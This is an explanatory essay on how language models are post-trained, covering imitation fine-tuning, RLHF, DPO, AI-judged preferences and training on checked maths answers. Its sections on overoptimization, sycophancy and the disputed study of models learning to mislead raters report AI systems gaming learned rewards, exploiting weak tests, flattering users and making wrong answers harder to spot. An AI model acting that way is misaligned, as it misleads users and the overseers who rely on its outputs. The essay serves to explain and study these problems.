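These figures include ties, so GPT-4's answer was strictly better 57% of the time. Even so, LIMA did better than DaVinci003, a commercial model with preference training. That result is weaker evidence against RLHF than it looks, because the two started from different base models. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 other demonstrations. In separate tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers improved performance, while more examples of the same kind did little.

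Crowd workers' ratings may not show whether imitation has made a model more capable. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But when the researchers tested the imitation models on factual questions, coding and exams, the models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse.

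On Natural Questions, the set of factual questions that GPT-3 also faced, the effect depended on what the demonstrations covered:

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad mix did teach the model ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83%. GPT-4 judged that 98% of the imitation model's answers had an authoritative tone, compared with 57% of the base model's. In one example, the imitation model explained a technical point about reinforcement learning in the same layout as ChatGPT but got it completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert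 knowledge could easily miss such errors.

LIMA was also rated by crowd workers, and its training examples were chosen for their uniform, helpful style, so some of its success may reflect style. But both papers conclude that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model helped far more than additional imitation data.

Schulman predicted that a smaller model trained on ChatGPT's answers would make things up more often, and accuracy on Natural Questions did fall after training on the broad mix. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the drop to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. Training on targeted answers, some of which the base model presumably didn't know, raised accuracy. But the scores count only correct answers, so they don't show whether either model became more or less likely to guess.

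Demonstrations can do more than set a tone. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with 1,000 task-specific examples, using the same 8-billion-parameter base model. The task-specific examples led to much better results on school maths problems and multi-step reasoning questions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what post-training changes is style, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

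Supervised fine-tuning can be enough when a task is narrow and someone can supply good answers to it. After training on about 6,000 such answers, the larger of Gudibande and colleagues' models closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between its base model and ChatGPT on Natural Questions. They argued that developers would need a vast and varied set of demonstrations, far closer in scale to pretraining, to match ChatGPT across tasks this way.

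## How does preference training work, and what did it add?

In RLHF, the standard form of preference training, developers train a reward model to predict people's judgements of a language model's answers, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues used this procedure for summaries of Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the varied requests of OpenAI's customers.

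### From rankings to a reward model

In the summary project, contractors compared two summaries at a time. Before reading the post being summarized, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which revealed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. The team collected 64,832 comparisons over several rounds, and the later rounds included summaries from improved versions of the model.

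Ouyang and colleagues sped up the collection of comparisons by asking contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, including ties.

These comparisons overlap heavily. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together and treated them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt together prevented this overfitting.

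To make a reward model, developers typically take a language model and replace its last layer, so that it outputs one number instead of a probability for every possible token. Call this number r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. If a person preferred answer a to answer b, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person will prefer a. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. If the reward model's score for a is 1 higher than its score for b, the loss is about 0.3 when the person chose a and about 1.3 when the person chose b. In the second case, training narrows the gap.

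When 73% of people prefer one answer to another, the loss is lowest when the two scores are about one point apart. The reward model can therefore learn both which answer most people prefer and how large that majority is. Only the difference between scores affects the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Both teams shifted the scores so that answers written by people averaged zero.

A reward model fitted this way predicts people's choices about as well as other people do. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. On new comparisons, reward models picked the answer a contractor preferred 72.4% of the time if they had trained on that contractor's judgements, and 69.6% of the time if they had not.

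### Raising the score without drifting too far

Both teams used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a separate value model predicts the policy's expected score. If the value model predicted 0.4 and the answer scored 1.1, PPO makes the tokens in that answer more probable. It also keeps each update small. With the setting Ouyang and colleagues chose, moving a token's probability more than 20% in the favoured direction brings no further gain.

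A reward model gives reliable scores only for answers similar to the ones people compared. A policy that trains against it for long enough will find answers that it overrates, a problem called overoptimization. Both teams therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the supervised model that training started from. The average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. The coefficient β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the supervised model.

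Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05, so a log-probability ratio of 20 subtracts 1 point from the reward, enough to cancel a lead that would win 73% of comparisons. A ratio of 20 means that the answer has become 485 million times as probable, but in a 40-token summary, each token only has to become 1.65 times as probable on average. The team's two final policies had average ratios of 14 and 18, so the penalty subtracted an average of 0.7 and 0.9 points from their higher scores.

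The penalty also keeps the policy's answers varied. Without it, the policy could learn to give only one high-scoring answer to each prompt.

RLHF is much harder to run than supervised fine-tuning. Developers have to manage a policy, a copy of the starting model, a reward model and a value model, and the policy has to generate new answers throughout training. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day) to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

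### Summaries that people preferred to the demonstrations

Stiennon and colleagues asked contractors to compare each model's summaries with those that Reddit users had written for the same posts. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won 61% of these comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. Training a larger model on feedback improved results further. The 6.7-billion-parameter version earned the top mark for 45% of its summaries, more than double the share for the supervised model of the same size.

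So a model trained on judgements wrote better summaries than the average demonstration, while much larger models trained only to imitate those demonstrations did worse. The Reddit users who wrote the demonstrations were not expert summarizers, so the result doesn't show that feedback can make a model better than skilled writers.

The improvement also carried over to news articles, although the models had received feedback only on Reddit posts. The larger model trained with feedback scored 5.25 on a seven-point scale for its news summaries. A model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries scored 5.4, and its summaries were nearly twice as long.

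### InstructGPT and its side effects

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers. These prompts needed no demonstrations or rankings, because the reward model scored the answers.

Contractors then compared the models on prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. From worst to best, the models were plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt, the model trained on demonstrations, and the models trained with PPO. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

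Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors who had produced it. The model had therefore learned more than the tastes of the people who trained it, though OpenAI hired both groups through the same companies. On tasks such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

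InstructGPT also picked up habits that its judges had rewarded. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect it hedged like this because they had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. It also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

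Training with PPO also made the model worse at several standard tests. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with solved examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading, F1 score) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic, F1 score) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU score) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
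| HellaSwag (story endings, accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, so that the policy also had to keep predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. The full objective, which training makes as large as possible, is:

J = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

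The first average, E, runs over prompts x and the policy's answers y, and the second runs over pretraining texts z. The team set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining texts for each of the policy's answers. Most of the losses in the table disappeared, and contractors liked the answers about as much as before. A stronger KL penalty did not have the same effect. In tests on the smallest model, the scores on SQuAD and DROP didn't fully recover even with β at 100 times its usual value.

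The repair was less complete when the prompt contained no solved examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the repaired model scored 15.2. The model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8, so most of that loss can't be attributed to reinforcement learning.

### Did longer answers or extra data explain the gains?

The feedback models in the summary project wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. In one example, a 20-year-old asks for tips before a date at the beach. The supervised model's summary mentions the date, the beach and the request for advice. The feedback model's slightly longer summary adds that this is the writer's first ever date, that the couple will cycle there and that the writer is nervous. It is more informative, but a reader who wanted the shortest usable summary might choose the supervised model's.

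To estimate how much length mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted contractors' choices from which model wrote each summary and how the lengths compared. They then used it to calculate the result for summaries of equal length. Adjusting for length removed about a third of the larger feedback model's advantage over the supervised model. Contractors would still have preferred the feedback model's summaries to those written by Reddit users about 65% of the time, down from about 70%.

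The reward model favored longer summaries more strongly than people did. The researchers had contractors edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made a summary longer, the reward model scored the new version higher 89% of the time, about as often as other contractors preferred it. When the edit made a summary shorter, the reward model scored the new version higher only about 65% of the time, while contractors preferred it 76% of the time.

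Later work gives more reason for caution, because longer answers can account for part or nearly all of RLHF's apparent gain, depending on the data. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) examined RLHF on three datasets and found that it relied "to a surprising extent" on making answers longer. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, repeated the Reddit experiment with Google's models. People preferred their RLHF summaries to a supervised model's 73% of the time, and the RLHF model stayed ahead after a correction for length. But on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, no meaningful improvement remained after they corrected for length.

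A second criticism is that Stiennon and colleagues' supervised model may have lost partly because its demonstrations cost far less than the comparisons. A similar criticism applies to InstructGPT, whose supervised model learned from about 13,000 prompts while its reward model had rankings for 33,000.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, came closer to a fair test. In more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, they held the total number of examples fixed, at up to 20,000, and varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons. With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger totals, using a larger share of comparisons improved results. For summaries, helpful answers and school maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations worked as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations.

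Their main experiments treated a comparison and a demonstration as equally expensive. This probably didn't favour comparisons, because a demonstration cost about twice as much in the maths data they generated with GPT-4o. The study can't directly settle the 2020 question, since it used simpler training methods than PPO, but it suggests that comparisons teach a model something that the same number of demonstrations would not.

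It also shows why developers kept the demonstrations. Applying preference training directly to a base model improved its maths only slightly, because the model often gave one-word answers and didn't learn from the comparisons to write out its steps in the required format. Spending a tenth of the budget on demonstrations first largely fixed this.

### Why judging can be easier than writing

A judge can improve a model's answers without being able to write better ones. Suppose a model writes a good answer 30% of the time, and a judge who sees one good and one bad answer picks the good one 75% of the time. If the model writes two answers and the judge chooses between them, the chosen answer is good 40.5% of the time, compared with 30% if the judge picks at random.

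A model can even judge its own answers. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose the best of the answers they had written. The chosen answers won more than half of their comparisons even when the models had only two to choose from, and they won more often as the number of answers grew. The larger model gained more from choosing.

In practice, training a separate reward model usually works better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. The reason isn't obvious, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to fit it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealized assumptions both methods produce the same policy.

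Their explanation is that a rule for recognizing a good summary can be much simpler than a procedure for writing one, so a model can learn the rule more easily from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by this rule. Swamy and colleagues tested this and several rival explanations on the Reddit summaries and found the most support for this one, although they couldn't conclusively exclude the others.

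The advantage disappears when people can't tell which answer is better. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, even the researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries were varied samples from the same feedback-trained model. One post described its writer's anxiety about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary included doubts the writer had never expressed, while the other was accurate but left out most of the story. Four contractors chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

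Another problem is that InstructGPT's reward model learned little about specialist subjects from experts, because OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge.

Producing more answers doesn't make up for a weak judge. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality selected the answer it scored highest out of 4,096. This gave only half the improvement that a perfect judge would have achieved.

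### Simpler ways to train on preferences

DPO, the method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. When the reward r includes a KL penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. An answer's reward therefore equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers share a prompt, so developers can put the policy's own probabilities into the reward model's loss: −log σ(β log[π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)] − β log[π(b | x)/π₀(b | x)]). Training then makes the preferred answer, a, more probable relative to b, with the largest changes where the policy still favours the wrong answer. On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared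 with 57% for PPO, and people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. Those experiments used models with at most 6 billion parameters, and Swamy and colleagues cite several later comparisons in which methods that keep sampling and scoring new answers did better. DPO still became widely used because it is much easier to run.

Developers can also have an AI model supply the preferences. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm for a model at Anthropic. The model criticized and rewrote its own harmful answers according to these principles, and the team used the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning. A second model then read pairs of answers and judged which one better fitted a principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm, which the team combined with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to fit a reward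 model. Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. It also rarely dodged sensitive questions, whereas earlier human judges had rewarded dodging. Lee and colleagues compared the two sources of preferences and found that people preferred summaries from a model trained on AI judgements to a supervised model's 71% of the time. The figure for human judgements was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. They estimated that AI judgements cost less than a tenth as much. But an AI judge can repeat the same mistake across a whole dataset, whereas some errors cancel out when many people do the judging. Lee and colleagues found, for example, that the order of two answers could sway the AI judge, so they asked it about each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

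## Why were human preferences not enough for hard problems?

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues expected people to struggle to judge answers to harder tasks. They suggested training AI systems to help people judge, which would have kept preferences as the training signal. In 2025, DeepSeek instead used fixed rules to score R1's answers to maths, coding and logic problems.

### DeepSeek's stated reasons

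*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for keeping neural reward models out of this part of the training. DeepSeek's researchers had found them prone to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, meaning that a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Retraining a reward model also takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process. The researchers excluded both outcome reward models, which score only the final result, and process reward models, which score each intermediate step.

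DeepSeek still used reward models for general requests that a rule can't score. For the helpfulness reward model, it used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare each pair of answers four times with their positions shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar across the dataset, to discourage a bias towards long answers.

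Even so, the R1 researchers used preference rewards sparingly. R1's final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and they added preference rewards only for the last 400 because they found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps using only rule-based rewards.

This is direct evidence of one developer's motives. Two other explanations are that human raters make mistakes and that preference training did little for problem solving. There is evidence for both, but the claim that they led developers to change their methods is an inference.

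### What happens when a policy chases a learned reward?

Stiennon and colleagues had seen learned rewards fail in their summary project. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked contractors to compare the results with summaries written by Reddit users. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization contractors liked them less, although the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. One of these policies had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model, more than ten times that of the project's final policies.

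The same thing happened with the overlap score ROUGE. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model. Overoptimization can therefore affect any score that only approximates what the developer wants, even if it wasn't learned from human judgments.

Measuring overoptimization precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized policies against the proxies. At each point in the optimization, they could measure both the proxy score and the gold score.

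They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas describe the average gold score R, measured from the starting policy's score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

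The coefficient α sets how fast the true score climbs, and β sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Both depend on the optimization method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for n up to 60,000 well.

Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The table shows the reinforcement learning curve for α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, which are illustrative values, not measured ones:

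| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 625 | 25 | −1.09 |

In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have thought the model was still improving.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy picked from 10 answers, it chose "A sponge". When it picked from 100, it chose a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

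Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer whose proxy score is 2 points above the mean then has a true score only 1 point above the mean, on average. The noise makes the true improvement smaller than the measured one, but it does not make answers worse on average.

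Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score to a separate problem, mainly answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If the longer answer was always better in the comparisons used for training, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when more length no longer helps. In other experiments, the researchers had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

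The KL penalty didn't solve this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Training without a separate reward model didn't solve it either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

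### What if the raters are wrong?

Gao and colleagues' experiment uses the gold model as the truth, but that model only imitates human raters. Of 30,000 answers to the riddle, the one the proxy scored highest was about potholes, and the gold model scored it above "A sponge". Even a reward model that perfectly predicted people's choices would reproduce their mistakes.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted new contractors' choices about 70% of the time. If the contractors were equally careful and disagreed only because of independent slips, each would have been right about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. Such slips average out over many comparisons, but mistakes that most raters share don't, and they don't lower the agreement rate either.

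Favouring answers that flatter the user would be one such mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, or seeking people's approval in unwanted ways. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by responding to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

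The team tested whether raters reward this behaviour using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer people had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on new comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. A reward model trained on such data therefore learns to reward truthfulness as one quality among many.

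The team also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They compared corrections with persuasive answers that agreed with the user, which they had picked from 4,096 samples to make the test hard. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

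Finally, the researchers had the preference model choose the best of 4,096 answers from a model prompted to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its choices were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. So for many of these misconceptions, the 4,096 answers included a truthful one, but the preference model chose a sycophantic one.

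It's less clear that preference training causes sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy after each training stage of three open models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The three models were trained with DPO or a similar method, so these results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning against a reward model.

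*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also found that, in the comparisons themselves, the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Preferences may therefore not be the main source of sycophancy, but training on them hasn't removed it. Sharma and colleagues point out that a preference model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2. Training on checked answers doesn't reliably remove it either. One of Yang and colleagues' models, OLMo 3, sided with users' stated opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% of the time in its final version, which had also trained on verifiable rewards.

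### Can training make errors harder to spot?

A model might also learn to hide its mistakes from raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions with known answers. In a reading task, 35 people each had three minutes to check a model's answer and argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer as correct:

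| Task | Source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of people's judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. In the reading task, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but raters usually caught the errors in such programs with their first test.

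These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and attributed much of the effect to major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. In the reading task, for example, the reward model never received the passage, so it could score how plausible an argument was but not whether the answer was right. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. In a version posted on LessWrong, they add that they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

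The programming result also shows a policy exploiting an incomplete automatic check, which is a different lesson from the one in the paper's title. The reward came from running two simple tests, which Wen and colleagues chose because their raters tended to write simple tests too. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

### Did RLHF make GPT-4 better at exams?

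OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), using the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. The six maths exams show a similarly small change on average:

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
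| AP Statistics | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| AMC 10 | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| AMC 12 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Average of these six | 53.9% | 55.0% |

Some of the large changes reflect very few questions. AMC 12, a competition for secondary-school students, has only 25 questions, so the gain of 12 percentage points comes from three more correct answers.

The prompts included solved questions with explanations, which showed the base model how to reply. This made the comparison fairer but left out one of the main benefits of RLHF: users don't need to write such prompts. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison for written answers because its method of collecting them would have favoured the model that could follow instructions.

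OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the capability of GPT-4's base model. To improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning, it instead added problems from the training sets of MATH and GSM-8K, two collections of maths problems, to the model's training data.

Other results were mixed. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that the base model scored 3–5% higher than the released model on medical benchmarks. *FLASK* (2023) found that an RLHF version of Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, was better than the original at logical thinking but worse at the other skills tested, possibly because its new training data was of lower quality. But in Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter's experiments, training on preference comparisons improved small models' school maths once a few demonstrations had taught them the format.

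Preference training can therefore help with reasoning, but GPT-4's results gave developers little reason to expect large gains from doing more of it. This is unsurprising if raters can't reliably tell whether a solution to a hard problem is correct.

### Could better reward models have been enough?

Supporters of RLHF could reply that these problems come from small reward models, limited data and unaided raters, and some evidence supports each of these explanations.

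Larger reward models resist overoptimization better. Gao and colleagues found that under reinforcement learning, β shrank steadily as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. In the illustrative curve above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak from a KL divergence of about 55 to about 400 and raise the best gold score from 1.48 to 3.01. A larger policy didn't make overoptimization worse.

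More comparisons also help, but the gains shrink quickly. In the summary project, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a limit on how much a policy can gain from M comparisons at a KL divergence of K. This limit is roughly proportional to the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would therefore raise the limit by only about 9%.

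The formula closely fitted the results from reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which a 70-billion-parameter reward model had labelled. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The tests did not include human raters or full training of a policy.

All the comparisons in that experiment came from the starting policy. Developers can instead collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of answers it now has to score. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay constant and that distances add across rounds. In the illustrative curve, one round of training to d = 10 gives a gold score of 1.39, while two rounds of d = 5 with a new reward model in between give 2.78. They expect this estimate to break down if the rounds become too short.

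AI can also improve the judging. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the text that Claude 2's preference model scored, its choices became more truthful, though still well short of the ideal judge's. Lee and colleagues had shown that AI judgements of summaries can replace human ones at much lower cost. But DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on AI judgements, with safeguards against position and length bias, and still limited its use to 400 steps.

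RLHF could probably have gone further on hard problems than it had by 2024. The most promising way to improve it is to keep retraining the reward model on new comparisons, but DeepSeek gave the resources needed for retraining as one of its two reasons for avoiding learned rewards. If a maths problem has a known answer, a program can check the policy's latest attempt as reliably as its first, without retraining.

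## How were checked answers used in training before o1?

OpenAI researchers were using automatically checked maths answers in training by October 2021, five months before the company published its InstructGPT paper. Over the next two and a half years, several groups used such checks to pick solutions, build training data and compute rewards. Most of their methods helped, though often modestly, and human preferences remained the more prominent training signal.

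### Choosing among many solutions

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them, but GPT-3 often failed even after fine-tuning on the 7,500 training problems and their written solutions. Extrapolating from models of different sizes, the researchers estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems with fine-tuning alone.

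In one approach, a fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. A second model, called a verifier, learned from these marks to predict whether a solution was correct. On test problems, where it had no answer key, the verifier picked the solution it rated most likely to be correct from 100 new ones. A 6-billion-parameter model using this method slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters.

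The automatic check provided training labels only for the verifier, the model that judged solutions, and not for the model that wrote them. Accuracy rose as the 6-billion-parameter verifier chose from more solutions, up to about 400, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier overrates, as happens with reward models trained on preferences.

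Their extrapolation soon looked far too pessimistic. *TinyGSM* (2023) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on synthetic problems and solutions from GPT-3.5. With a trained verifier, the model reached 81.5% on GSM8K.

### Training on the solutions that pass

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used the check to train the model that writes the solutions. Their method is a loop:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, then have it write its reasoning and an answer for every training problem.
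2. Keep the solutions that reach the right answer and discard the rest.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the solutions kept.
4. Have the new model attempt all the problems again, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training data. As a partial remedy, the researchers gave the model the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. For the baker's problem, the model would see that the answer is 22 and have to explain why. The researchers then trained the model on this reasoning with the hint removed.

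STaR looks like supervised fine-tuning, but it approximates reinforcement learning. Let R(x, y) be 1 if solution y to problem x reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. To raise the expected reward J, an algorithm should change the policy's parameters in this direction:

∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

A reward of 0 removes a wrong solution from the average, just as discarding it does. A right solution contributes the ordinary fine-tuning update. STaR differs from standard reinforcement learning mainly in taking many training steps before it samples again. It also never directly lowers the probability of wrong solutions.

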